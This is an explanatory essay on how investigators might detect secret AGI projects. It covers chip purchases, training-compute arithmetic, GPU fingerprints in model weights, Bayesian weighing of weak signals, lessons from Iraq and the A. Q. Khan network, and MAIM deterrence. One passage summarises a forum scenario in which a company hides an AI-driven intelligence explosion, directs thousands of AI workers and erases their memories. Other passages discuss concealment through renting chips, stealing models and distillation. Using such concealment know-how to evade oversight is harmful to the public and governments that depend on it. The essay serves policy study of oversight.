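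People who knew about the cluster mostly thought it was harmless. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reports that Liang's acquaintances considered it a quirky hobby, and that one of his business partners later told the Financial Times "We didn't take him seriously". Liang had told the partner that he wanted 10,000 chips to train his own models, but the partner thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do that. Others assumed that the chips were for predicting prices, or that the fund was talking up AI to attract attention. Liang answered both theories in a May 2023 interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu (于), 2023), saying that a few cards would be enough for investing alone and that the fund was no longer raising much money from the public.

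The hardware itself was ambiguous evidence. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the cluster's designers chose a cheaper version of the A100 because most AI models in 2021 were small. They also saved heavily on networking, which by their figures made up 3% of the combined cost of servers and network, compared with 17% for a cluster built to Nvidia's standard design. An investigator who expected a serious AI developer to spend a lot on fast connections would have been misled. The designers added faster links between the chips later, when large language models became important.

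So the purchase was good evidence that High-Flyer was serious about AI research, but it could not have shown that the fund was building AGI, because its plans were still changing. Once they were settled, investigators could learn about them without tracking chips, because High-Flyer announced DeepSeek in 2023 and Liang said in the same interview that the goal was AGI. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called the company the Chinese AI lab to watch despite its low profile. Investors were still surprised in January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

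Observers then debated how many chips DeepSeek had. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the full training of V3, the model that R1 builds on, at 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At $2 per GPU-hour, that came to $5.576 million. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consulting firm, cited anonymous sources for 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s), plus the 10,000 A100s. It estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

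Both claims could be true, because one describes a single training run and the other describes everything the companies owned. DeepSeek's report had said its figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The 60,000 chips in the SemiAnalysis total come to only about 28,000 H100e, because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed and an A100 about 32%. V3's training run would have used about 7% of that capacity.

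DeepSeek published enough to check its own claim. Multiplying six operations by the number of parameters a model uses at a time and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data gives a good approximation of training compute. For V3 this is:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing the training compute by the 2.664 million GPU-hours of the main training stage gives about 343 trillion operations a second per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. That utilisation is ordinary, so 2,048 H800s could have done the work in the time DeepSeek reported, though this doesn't prove that they did.

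DeepSeek would have had a reason to lie if it had used H100s, which it could not legally buy. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of V3's engineering tricks make sense only for chips with slow connections, such as H800s. This is good evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s, but it doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s.

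DeepSeek's models were much better evidence of its capability than either chip total, and outsiders could test them while the chip totals were still disputed. V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and American researchers soon reproduced some of DeepSeek's results. CSIS judged that the models were broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024 and that their efficiency gains fit existing trends.

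### Working backwards from a finished model

A similar dispute over DeepSeek's next major model, V4, produced better technical evidence. In February 2026 an American official said that DeepSeek had trained V4 on banned Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew. The official expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs of the chips' use before releasing the model, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

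DeepSeek's models seem to carry a trace of the chips used to make them. Developers begin by filling a new model with random-looking numbers, and the pattern depends on how many processor cores share the work, which is 132 on a Hopper chip and 148 or 152 on a Blackwell. Traces of the pattern survive training. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reported Blackwell patterns in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. However, it identifies only the chips that created the starting numbers, and a developer could have switched to different chips for training.

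Unemployment Labs then estimated each model's training compute from its size and training data, assumed 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months, and solved the compute formula for the number of chips. Its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs, with a wider range of 1,000 to 8,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. That match gives only limited support to the Kimi K3 estimate, because V3's utilisation happened to be about 35% and nobody outside Moonshot knows the figure for Kimi K3. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers are not confident in their chip counts.

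If the estimate for Kimi K3 is even roughly right, it is worrying for anyone who searches for projects by size. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the estimated 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs would equal 5,000 to 7,500 H100e and need less than 10 megawatts. That is smaller than the sites analysts can reliably find in satellite images. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

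Moonshot must have used many more chips for experiments and serving customers, and it may also have learned from other companies' models, so a secret project could not expect to do as well with 3,000 GPUs alone. But a project could spread its experiments over several sites and years, and each site might attract little attention.

The fingerprint would not help detect a careful secret project, because it works only on models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, and such a project would have no reason to publish any.

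### Capability without an unusual purchase

A project can avoid buying chips by renting them. Renting 100,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $430 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, while buying them would cost nearly $3 billion. Rental prices may well be higher in the current shortage. An and colleagues estimated that two years of cloud fees could pay for a whole cluster, so renting suits a single big run better than years of experiments.

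Chinese companies have had a particular reason to rent chips abroad, as some of Megaspeed's customers may have done. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using...*, they could apparently still rent Blackwells legally in other countries in mid-November 2026. A licensing rule that took effect a few days later now restricts this. A rental would appear in the cloud company's billing records, not in a chipmaker's order book.

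A project that steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form, which fits in the memory of one server with eight H200s. The project could therefore start with a purchase too small for anyone to notice, although the leading private models may be larger and running thousands of copies at once would require far more hardware.

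In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) argues that China's motives for stealing AI technology are growing. Anthropic had not released Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, so a foreign government that wanted to know what the model could do would have to steal it. Lohn also warns about the theft of algorithms and practical knowledge. This knowledge might be more useful than a stolen model to a secret project with its own chips, because the project could use it to train better models.

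Distillation is a slower way to benefit from another company's training compute. The project asks that company's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI estimates that this could reduce the computing needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation doesn't take much data by the standards of AI training. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

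A distilled copy is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distillation is also a poor way to overtake the leading developers, because they can keep their best models private. It leaves records too, since the questions go through the other company's computers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, though Lohn says it is unclear whether American law forbids it.

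### Secret work inside a known company

A known AI company could start a secret project by reassigning some of its accelerators, and investors would see no change in its total spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour, 5% of that would rent about 114,000 H100s for the quarter, more than the 100,000 in the worked example.

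*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, considers a more ambitious version, in which a company uses AI systems to speed up its own AI research and hides how quickly they are improving. The post calls this somewhat unlikely but plausible. It notes that data centers for customers look very similar to those for internal AI researchers, and that the company would have built most of its data centers before the secret work began.

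Such a company would have to keep its staff quiet, and hundreds of people might normally know about a project this large. According to the post, AI workers would make secrecy much easier because a few senior researchers could direct thousands of them. The company could record everything the AI workers did and erase their memories. It could also use AI to monitor its remaining human employees for leaks.

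There are some strong objections to the idea of a secret project. The company would have to keep raising money, and investors like to see popular products. Foreign intelligence agencies might also find out anyway. According to the post, the company could address the money problem by selling weaker models while using its best ones internally. The post's middle estimate of the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion, and Anthropic now spends $10 billion in about three months. Still, a company that diverted most of its computing power would have much less for customers, who might notice slower service or tighter usage limits.

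Outsiders could estimate how much computing a company's public models need and compare it with how much the company has. A surplus would be normal, because ordinary research also uses a great deal of computing, so even a large one would not by itself reveal a secret project. The estimate would also require knowing how many requests the company handles and how efficiently it handles them, and a company with a secret technical lead could serve its customers with models that need unusually little computing.

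Mathematical results from 2026 show that companies have powerful models the public can't use. In October, the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams credited an internal Anthropic model with the proof that refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reported that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces.

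People learned about these abilities when the results became public, not by counting chips. OpenAI and Anthropic buy and rent their hardware openly, and analysts had estimated the capacity of many of the data centers they use, but nothing in those estimates indicated that either company had a model that could solve these problems. Companies with internal models this strong could presumably have kept them secret for longer, at least until an employee talked.

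Both companies say openly that they are building advanced AI, so these are not examples of secret AGI projects. But they do show that one can infer almost nothing about what a known company has achieved from a lack of suspicious purchases.

### The limit that hardware sets

Hardware does limit how large a training run a project could have finished by a given date. To estimate the limit, an investigator assumes that the project used its chips about as well as anyone could. With every chip on one run for 180 days at 50% utilisation, the results are:

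| Cluster | Maximum training compute |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100,000 H100e | 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Colossus 2 (1,475,000 H100e) | 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A project at the top of that range could have matched Grok 3's training run, but not a run ten times larger. This limit is approximate, because 8-bit arithmetic could double it and a longer run would raise it further. But even a year-long run in 8-bit arithmetic on 100,000 H100e would reach only about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

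The delivery date matters as much as the number of chips. If a project receives its accelerators in June, it can't finish a 90-day run on them before September, and it will probably need several weeks to install and test them first. Reliable delivery records can show that a project could not yet have finished a run of a certain size, if it had no other chips and rented none.

The limit also shrinks relative to the leaders' compute every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, a secret project that matched the leaders in 2026 and bought nothing more would have a fifth of their training compute in 2027. But if algorithms became ten times as efficient in the same year, the project could use its old chips to train a model that would have needed ten times as many in 2026. It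 could fall behind the leading companies and still build a model considerably more powerful than any they had when it bought the chips.

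## Weighing weak signals, false alarms and silence

Investigators need some reason to think a secret project exists before they can ask what it has achieved. They will usually have only weak signals, such as an odd order or an unexplained building, and long periods in which they see nothing. They can use simple arithmetic to work out how far each signal or period of silence should change their minds.

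### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agency is watching 10,000 large chip buyers, and 1% of them, or 100, are secret projects. The agency looks for a signal, such as a delivery to a company with no known data center. The signal appears in 60% of secret projects and 10% of ordinary buyers, so the agency sees it in 60 secret projects and 990 ordinary buyers. A buyer that shows the signal has a 60 in 1,050 chance of being a secret project, or about 6%.

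The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6, so the odds become 6 to 99, which is again a probability of about 6%.

Three signals of this strength multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 and raise the probability to about 69%. This assumes that the signals are independent, so that an ordinary buyer who shows one is no more likely to show the others. But suppose the signals are a large prepayment, a long memory reservation and a request for secrecy, and buyers worried about a chip shortage always make all three. The second and third signals add nothing, and the probability stays at about 6%.

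Real signals usually overlap in part. If each further signal appears in 90% of the secret projects that have shown the earlier ones, and in 60% of the ordinary cases that have, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. All three signals together then give a 12% probability of a secret project. People who took OpenAI for Broadcom's mystery customer mistakenly treated several clues from one chip project as separate confirmations.

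Seeing no signal is weak evidence too, this time against a secret project. It multiplies the odds by 40% divided by 90%, or 0.44, which lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.4%. The probability doesn't fall further because 40% of secret projects wouldn't show the signal.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. But several searches can find nothing for the same reason. A government that classifies a chip contract can probably also keep the building out of public permits and the utility's records, so finding nothing in all three places may be little stronger evidence against a secret project than finding nothing in one.

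The results also depend heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows:

| Base rate | After one signal | After three independent signals | After looking for one signal and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 18% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 6% | 69% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 40% | 96% | 5% |

Two analysts could agree completely about what a signal means and still put the chance of a secret project at 0.6% and 40%.

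### Iraq's aluminium tubes

American intelligence agencies made several of these mistakes before the Iraq war, and official inquiries later described them in detail. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. They obtained samples from a shipment on its way to Iraq.

Iraq could plausibly have wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs, or for the bodies of an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that it already made. The CIA thought centrifuges more likely, and the US Army's experts on conventional weapons supported this view by advising that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The Energy Department, which had its own centrifuge experts, disagreed. By April 2001 it had judged that a use such as "conventional ordnance production" was more likely, according to the Center for Public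 Integrity's *Key False Statements*. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA also thought the tubes were for rockets.

The CIA's view prevailed. In October 2002 a joint estimate reported that most agencies saw Iraq's pursuit of the tubes as "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

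The WMD Commission, an inquiry that President Bush ordered, concluded in its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) that the agencies could have worked this out before the war. The tubes had exactly the same material and dimensions as those in the rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had circulated the dimensions in August 2001, but the Army's two main rocket analysts said they had never received them. A Senate committee also concluded that the available information pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*.

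The CIA focused on whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge, and even the Energy Department agreed that they could. But a country that made this rocket had good reason to buy the tubes whether or not it had a nuclear program, so the likelihood ratio was probably close to 1.

The order was also oddly large for a centrifuge program. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this type to make one bomb a year, but it sought enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly developing nuclear weapons had ever run so many. The joint estimate treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version.

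The CIA's better argument was that Iraq had demanded more precision than a rocket seemed to need. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group learned that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications hoping to make the rockets more accurate, and partly to look effective to a demanding boss. An outside analyst could hardly have guessed these reasons. Companies also buy strange things for bad internal reasons, so investigators should expect some chip orders that make no sense and have nothing to do with a secret project.

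An earlier failure helps explain why the CIA was so confident. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found an Iraqi nuclear program far bigger than any intelligence agency had thought, and analysts were determined not to be fooled again. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story". Iraq would have said the same thing if the tubes really were for rockets, so its statement was not evidence for centrifuges. The WMD Commission found that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

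Some of the supporting evidence also came from fewer sources than it seemed to. Three reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger came from one foreign intelligence service and depended on forged documents. On biological weapons, the agencies received almost 100 reports from a single Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story. The Energy Department had been right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, partly because of the Niger reports.

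### The A. Q. Khan network

Procurement intelligence worked much better against Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*, Khan built a network of foreign suppliers to equip Pakistan's centrifuge program and later used it to sell nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Western agencies missed the beginning of A. Q. Khan's nuclear trade. In the mid-1980s he reportedly started ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. The agencies apparently didn't notice because they thought he was working only on Pakistan's program, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). A known AI company could exploit a similar assumption, since few people would ask why it was buying more chips.

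By 2000 American intelligence had learned that the network was sending centrifuge technology to Libya. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* reports that American intelligence had penetrated the network, apparently with the help of a mole. In October 2003 the United States and its allies diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to the Italian port of Taranto and found thousands of centrifuge components in containers labelled "used machine parts". Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons that December, and inspectors confirmed most of what the agencies had believed about its nuclear equipment.

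This success took years. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* reports that some officials said the intelligence from 2000 and 2001 was too limited to act on, while others said the CIA and the National Security Agency were too reluctant to risk losing their sources. Investigators who found a secret AGI project through an informant would face the same choice between stopping it and continuing to learn about it.

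The agencies were also much better at judging what Libya had bought than what it could do with those purchases. In 2001 they estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007, although two years earlier they had said 2015. Inspectors later found that 2007 was unrealistic because Libya was struggling to make the equipment work. The Commission's *Case Study* of Libya partly blames the error on the large amount of information about purchases, which may have led analysts to give that information too much weight. An analyst with excellent chip records and no information about a project's researchers could easily make the same mistake.

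### Why AI chips are harder to interpret

The biggest difference between AI chips and centrifuge parts is that the chips have a large civilian market. A shipment of thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya has almost no innocent explanation. If such a shipment appeared in 60% of secret weapons programs but only one in 10,000 ordinary cases, seeing one would raise the probability of a secret program from 1% to 98%. A shipment of thousands of AI accelerators could be for a cloud company, a bank or a university.

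Examining the hardware is also less useful here than it would have been with Iraq's aluminum tubes. The intelligence agencies could have resolved most of their disagreement about the tubes by comparing them with Iraq's rockets. A secret AGI project would use the same accelerators as everyone else, so even a perfect description of the chips would not reveal their purpose.

International law helps nuclear investigators too. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and have accepted inspections, so an undeclared enrichment plant is suspicious in itself. No comparable treaty covers AI, and a company that doesn't announce its data center is usually just being discreet.

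Early AI research leaves little physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have produced around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100-equivalents of compute. A project must test its ideas at a larger scale before relying on them, and this testing makes the project easier to detect. Still, Scher thinks AI research is harder to find than the weapons programs intelligence agencies have looked for in the past.

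Investigators also lack practice. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, observe that nuclear detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis. Inspectors gained broader powers after the discovery of Iraq's program in 1991, and analysts became better at combining trade and shipping data after the exposure of Khan's network. No secret AGI project has come to light, so nobody can check which signals would have revealed one.

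### Borrowing from anti-money-laundering

The 2026 forum post that proposed linking import, permit, power and hiring records took the idea from investigations of money laundering. The linked records would also include company ownership. If four small companies bought servers separately but had the same owner and the same warehouse, the links could show that they were one buyer. The post describes the idea as very raw, and its list of data sources came from a chatbot.

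Money launderers often split a large payment into small ones to avoid bank reporting rules, and investigators can detect this by looking at the payments together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests auditing organisations suspected of hiding chip purchases in a similar way. It argues that private companies in market economies could not easily conceal purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but that no single method would defeat a determined state. The claim about private companies looks optimistic, since the alleged $2.5 billion Supermicro scheme ran for more than two years before it became public.

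Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Chip sellers have some similar duties when they export, but only a government could demand their records, so the proposal would be far more powerful if a government carried it out.

Dependence between signals is a more serious problem. Anyone who builds a data center needs a permit, electricity, staff and chips, so all four signals often have the same innocent cause. A network that links them should be good at finding data centers but would be little help in identifying which of them are secret AGI projects.

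The network would also raise many false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts. Suppose there are 20,000, of which 10 belong to secret projects, and the network flags 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Investigators would have to check about 2,000 sites to find six secret projects.

The network might be more useful for finding records that should exist but don't. If a company has imported 5,000 servers but there is no record of a building, power contract or customers, those gaps are more informative than another permit would be. Searching for such gaps would still produce many false alarms, but it wouldn't flag every ordinary data center.

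Investigators would then need somebody who knows what the suspicious sites are for, as they did with Khan. Scher ranks eight ways to deal with covert AI projects by their likely benefits and drawbacks, and puts whistleblowers first. He suggests as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

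### Researchers who have not disappeared

Some people argue that there can't be a secret AGI project because the best AI researchers still work for well-known companies and speak at conferences. A government that wanted to build AGI quickly, they say, would have recruited many of them.

In a famous precedent for noticing such an absence, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov realised in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly suspected a secret bomb program and wrote to Stalin. The number of people who could lead AGI research is also fairly small. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, and only a fraction of those are prominent enough for outsiders to notice if they left.

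The Manhattan Project, the usual example of a large project kept secret, is weaker evidence than it seems. It employed about 120,000 people, and Harry Truman learned about the bomb only after becoming president. This shows that a government can keep a secret from its own senior politicians, but other scientists could still see that their colleagues had gone quiet.

A better objection is that researchers wouldn't have to disappear. A secret project inside a known company could use existing staff, who would keep the same employer and office. Leading AI companies already keep much of their research unpublished, so Flyorov's method would also work less well today.

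Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a secret project, split evenly between one that moves famous researchers to a hidden site and one inside a company. Suppose also that outsiders would notice such a move 90% of the time and would never think they saw one that hadn't happened. If they see no disappearances, the total probability falls from 1% to about 0.55%. The chance of a relocated project falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%, while the chance of one inside a company stays at about 0.5%, or about nine-tenths of the total.

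This sign will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Scher expects they may eventually do all of it, and notes that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

### When governments act on the evidence

Mistakes matter much more if governments use this evidence to decide whether to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that seems close to dominating its rivals through superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) could expect them to attack its project. They might start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Fear of this is supposed to stop any state from seeking such dominance.

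Each state therefore has to know what its rivals are building. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that it often won't. In one of his examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, so the United States does nothing until it is too late.

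Arnold thinks chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable measures of progress because better algorithms may matter just as much. He also expects breakthroughs to come too quickly for spies to keep up, and research to be spread over too many places for them to watch. Spying could increase tension, because a state that watches a rival's project can also steal from it.

In the worked example, a state that attacked every buyer that showed one weak signal would hit 990 ordinary buyers and 60 secret projects, more than 16 mistakes for every correct attack. If it waited for three independent signals, it would hit about 10 ordinary buyers and 22 secret projects, but miss the other 78 projects.

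Leaders might still choose to attack on weak evidence. If missing a real project would be L times as bad as attacking an innocent one, and an attack would certainly work, attacking minimises the expected harm whenever:

probability of a secret project > 1 / (1 + L)

A government that thought missing a project would be 20 times as bad as a mistaken attack would attack at any probability above 4.8%. One weak signal, which raises the probability to 6%, would be enough. A rival's nuclear weapons should make leaders more cautious, because a mistaken attack could start a much larger war.

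Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that a government that feared a rival's project would be tempted to attack on poor information even without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would make such an attack less likely by encouraging states to discuss what they would not tolerate, allow some verification, and begin with milder forms of sabotage.

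They are probably right that the temptation would exist anyway, since the calculation above doesn't depend on any agreement. Their proposals do less to solve the observation problem. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the limits states are supposed to enforce are unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some ambiguity can help deterrence, and that at least one limit is clear, namely AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond.

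That may be a sensible limit, but rivals could not tell from chip purchases whether a state had crossed it, because AI researchers and customer services run on the same hardware. Rivals would need inspectors or people inside the project, and states have not yet agreed to such inspections.

Starting with milder responses is the most useful part of the reply, because they need less evidence to justify them. A 6% chance of a secret project justifies asking a rival for an explanation or an inspection, but not bombing a building. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes. Governments would then need to be far more certain before acting, and chip purchases alone could rarely give them that certainty.
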